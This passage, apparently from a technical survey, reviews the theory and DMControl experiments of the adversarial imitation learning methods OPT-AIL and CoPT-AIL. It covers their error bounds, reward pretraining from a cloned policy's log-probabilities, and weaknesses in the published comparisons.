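Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested the neural version on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart, make a cheetah run, spin an object with a finger, make a hopper stand or hop, and make a walker stand, walk or run. Each expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward for one to three million steps. The learners received 1, 4, 7 or 10 expert trajectories and 500,000 environment interactions, with five random seeds per setting. They were compared with BC and four methods that also interact with the environment: IQLearn (which learns a Q-function directly), PPIL, FILTER and HyPE.

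OPT-AIL did far better than BC and at least as well as the other methods on every task. Its advantage was clearest with a single demonstration, when it was the only method to come close to the expert on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. On Hopper Hop and Walker Run, it also needed substantially fewer interactions to reach near-expert performance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues plot the average returns with the standard deviation across seeds.

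The runs show that a program built on OPT-AIL's two objectives can work with very few demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence for the theory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues read the advantage over BC as confirmation that AIL reduces compounding errors, but this claim is about how the gap grows with the horizon, which they did not vary. They also did not vary λ or remove the optimism term, so the contribution of optimism is unknown. Their appendix describes a reimplementation of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an earlier method that also trains its reward on old data, but they left it out of the plots, where it would have been a useful comparison.

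Tuning may explain part of OPT-AIL's advantage. OPT-AIL used a gradient penalty weight of 1 on three tasks and 10 on the other five, while the other methods used their published value of 10 on all eight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that they tried different values for those methods and found that the published value worked well.

### Why cloning the first policy helps little

An obvious way to save interactions is to start AIL from a cloned policy. Several groups have tried this, and Xu, Chen and colleagues summarise their experience: the clone's performance usually falls early in AIL training, and most of the head start is lost. To explain this, they analyse the algorithm with small policy steps and a best-responding reward described earlier, for problems with finitely many states. Let D_1 be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to those of the first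 policy, summed over an expert episode. Their Proposition 1 bounds the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

[ G_1(r⋆) − G_1(r_1) ]/K + 2√(2|S||A|H² log(H/δ)/N) + D_1/(ηK) + ηH³/2

where η is the step size of the policy updates.

D_1 can be as large as H log|A| if the first policy chooses uniformly among the actions, but it is of order |S||A|H/N, up to logarithms, if the first policy is a clone. Cloning therefore reduces the third term and permits a smaller step size, which reduces the fourth. But it does not improve the first reward r_1, which is random. If r_1 happens to favour turning, the first update makes the cloned robot more likely to turn, and later updates have to correct this. Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that this reward error is the main bottleneck.

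The sizes of the terms do not support this conclusion for long training runs. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 2H/K, because only one of the K rounds uses r_1. The table gives the order of each term for H = 10, 100 states, four actions, N = 40,000 and K = 1,000. It uses the best step size and omits constants and logarithms. The pretrained reward is the one in the next subsection, with a coverage constant of 2.

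| Source of error | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| First policy and step size | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 1 |

Cloning the policy accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the bound, but it brings little improvement in practice. One likely reason is that the analysed algorithm replaces the bad reward completely after one round, while a reward network changes by small gradient steps and may train the policy badly for thousands of rounds. The proposition identifies a source of error that practitioners had neglected, but it does not model how long this error lasts in a neural program.

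### The log-probability of an action as a reward

Xu, Chen and colleagues use potential-based shaping to get a better first reward. The reward error contains only differences between returns, and shaping does not change those differences, so it is enough for the first reward to be close to any one shaped version of r⋆.

Like Cao and colleagues, they assume that the expert maximises its reward plus the entropy of its action choices, and they call such an expert soft-optimal. Let Q_h and V_h now be the optimal values with this entropy bonus included. The expert's policy is then

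π_E,h(a | s) = exp( Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) )

Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation Q_h(s, a) = r⋆_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)] gives

log π_E,h(a | s) = r⋆_h(s, a) − V_h(s) + E[ V_{h+1}(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the shaped reward with Φ_h = V_h, so the log-probability of the expert's action is a shaped version of the true reward.

We can check this on the bridge. Suppose the robot has only one possible action in the river, so there is no entropy to gain there. Working backward from the last step, V_3 = log(2e + 1) = 1.86 on the bridge, V_2 = 3.58 and V_1 = 5.28. The log-probabilities are:

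| Step | Rolling slowly | Rolling fast | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −5.28 |
| 2 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −3.58 |
| 3 | −0.86 | −0.86 | −1.86 |

A robot that always rolls slowly collects −0.70 − 0.72 − 0.86 = −2.28 under this reward, and one that turns immediately collects −5.28. The difference is 3, the same as under r⋆.

The expert's probabilities are unknown, but behavioural cloning estimates them. CoPT-AIL (AIL with policy-reward co-pretraining) therefore clones the expert once, then uses the clone π_BC as the initial policy and log π_BC(a | s) as the initial reward. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The identity requires the expert's randomness to reflect how good each action is. If an expert always rolled slowly even though rolling fast was just as good, rolling fast would have a log-probability of minus infinity.

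### The CoPT-AIL theorem

With this first reward, the error G_1(r⋆) − G_1(r_1) becomes the sum of two divergences. One is the divergence from the expert to the clone in the states the expert visits, and the other is the divergence from the clone to the expert in the states the clone visits. Demonstrations make both small. Since they cover the expert's states and the second divergence concerns the clone's, the bound needs a coverage constant C, the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit the same state at the same step. Theorem 1 of Xu, Chen and colleagues bounds the gap by order

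C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H²/N) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN))

up to logarithms. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a soft-optimal expert, and exact Q-functions and expected rewards for each policy the algorithm produces. K therefore counts updates, and the theorem does not say how many episodes a learner needs to estimate these quantities.

Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that a clone's compounding errors hardly harm the pretrained reward, because the reward is evaluated on one state and action at a time. But these errors still enter the bound through C. On the bridge, the soft-optimal expert turns at the first step with probability 0.005. The proof calculates the clone's probabilities by adding one imaginary observation of every action, so if ten demonstrations contain no turn, the clone still turns with probability 1/13. It then visits the river at the second step 15 times as often as the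 expert, and C is at least 15. With 1,000 demonstrations containing the expected number of turns, the ratio of river visits at that step falls to about 1.2.

They find that the theorem improves on the bound for OAL, also with exact Q-functions, once N is at least of order C√(|S||A|H²/K). Part of the improvement comes from a sharper estimate of the demonstration error, which would hold without pretraining too. In both analyses, this term measures how badly the demonstrations can misrepresent the expert's return, but in OAL's bound it is √(|S||A|H³/N), which is larger than the theorem's by a factor of √H.

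### The CoPT-AIL experiments

The experiments used the same eight DMControl tasks with 10 or 20 expert trajectories and three random seeds. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as BC, IQLearn, PPIL, FILTER, HyPE and OLLIE, which also pretrains its reward. It came close to the expert with significantly fewer interactions on Cartpole Swingup, Hopper Hop, Hopper Stand and Finger Spin. These comparisons have some weaknesses. CoPT-AIL's reward and policy networks had 1,024 units per hidden layer, while those of the other AIL methods had 256. OLLIE ran without the additional data set it normally uses, and the experiments left out OPT-AIL.

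An ablation gives better evidence for pretraining the reward along with the policy. Xu, Chen and colleagues compared CoPT-AIL, which pretrains both, with plain AIL and with AIL that started from a cloned policy and a random reward. Pretraining only the policy brought little improvement and made training unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Pretraining both made learning faster and more stable, especially on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The experts came from DrQ-v2, which trains a deterministic policy without an entropy bonus, so the method helped even though the theorem's assumption about the expert did not hold.

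They also measured the first reward's error directly, using the benchmark's true rewards. The table gives G_1(r⋆) − G_1(r_1) divided by the horizon for the six tasks they report:

| Task | Pretrained reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 1.51 | 56.76 |
| Walker Run | 1.49 | 52.44 |
| Hopper Hop | 0.63 | 35.21 |
| Finger Spin | 1.93 | 27.66 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.84 | 7.30 |
| Cartpole Swingup | −10.77 | 2.69 |

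Pretraining reduced the error on five tasks. On Cartpole Swingup it made the error negative and larger in magnitude, meaning the pretrained reward exaggerated the expert's lead over the clone. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they contribute at most 1 to any of these figures. An error of 57 must therefore come almost entirely from the random network, whose outputs are far outside the range the theory allows. Pretraining thus partly corrects the scale of the reward, and a random reward kept between 0 and 1 might have done less damage.
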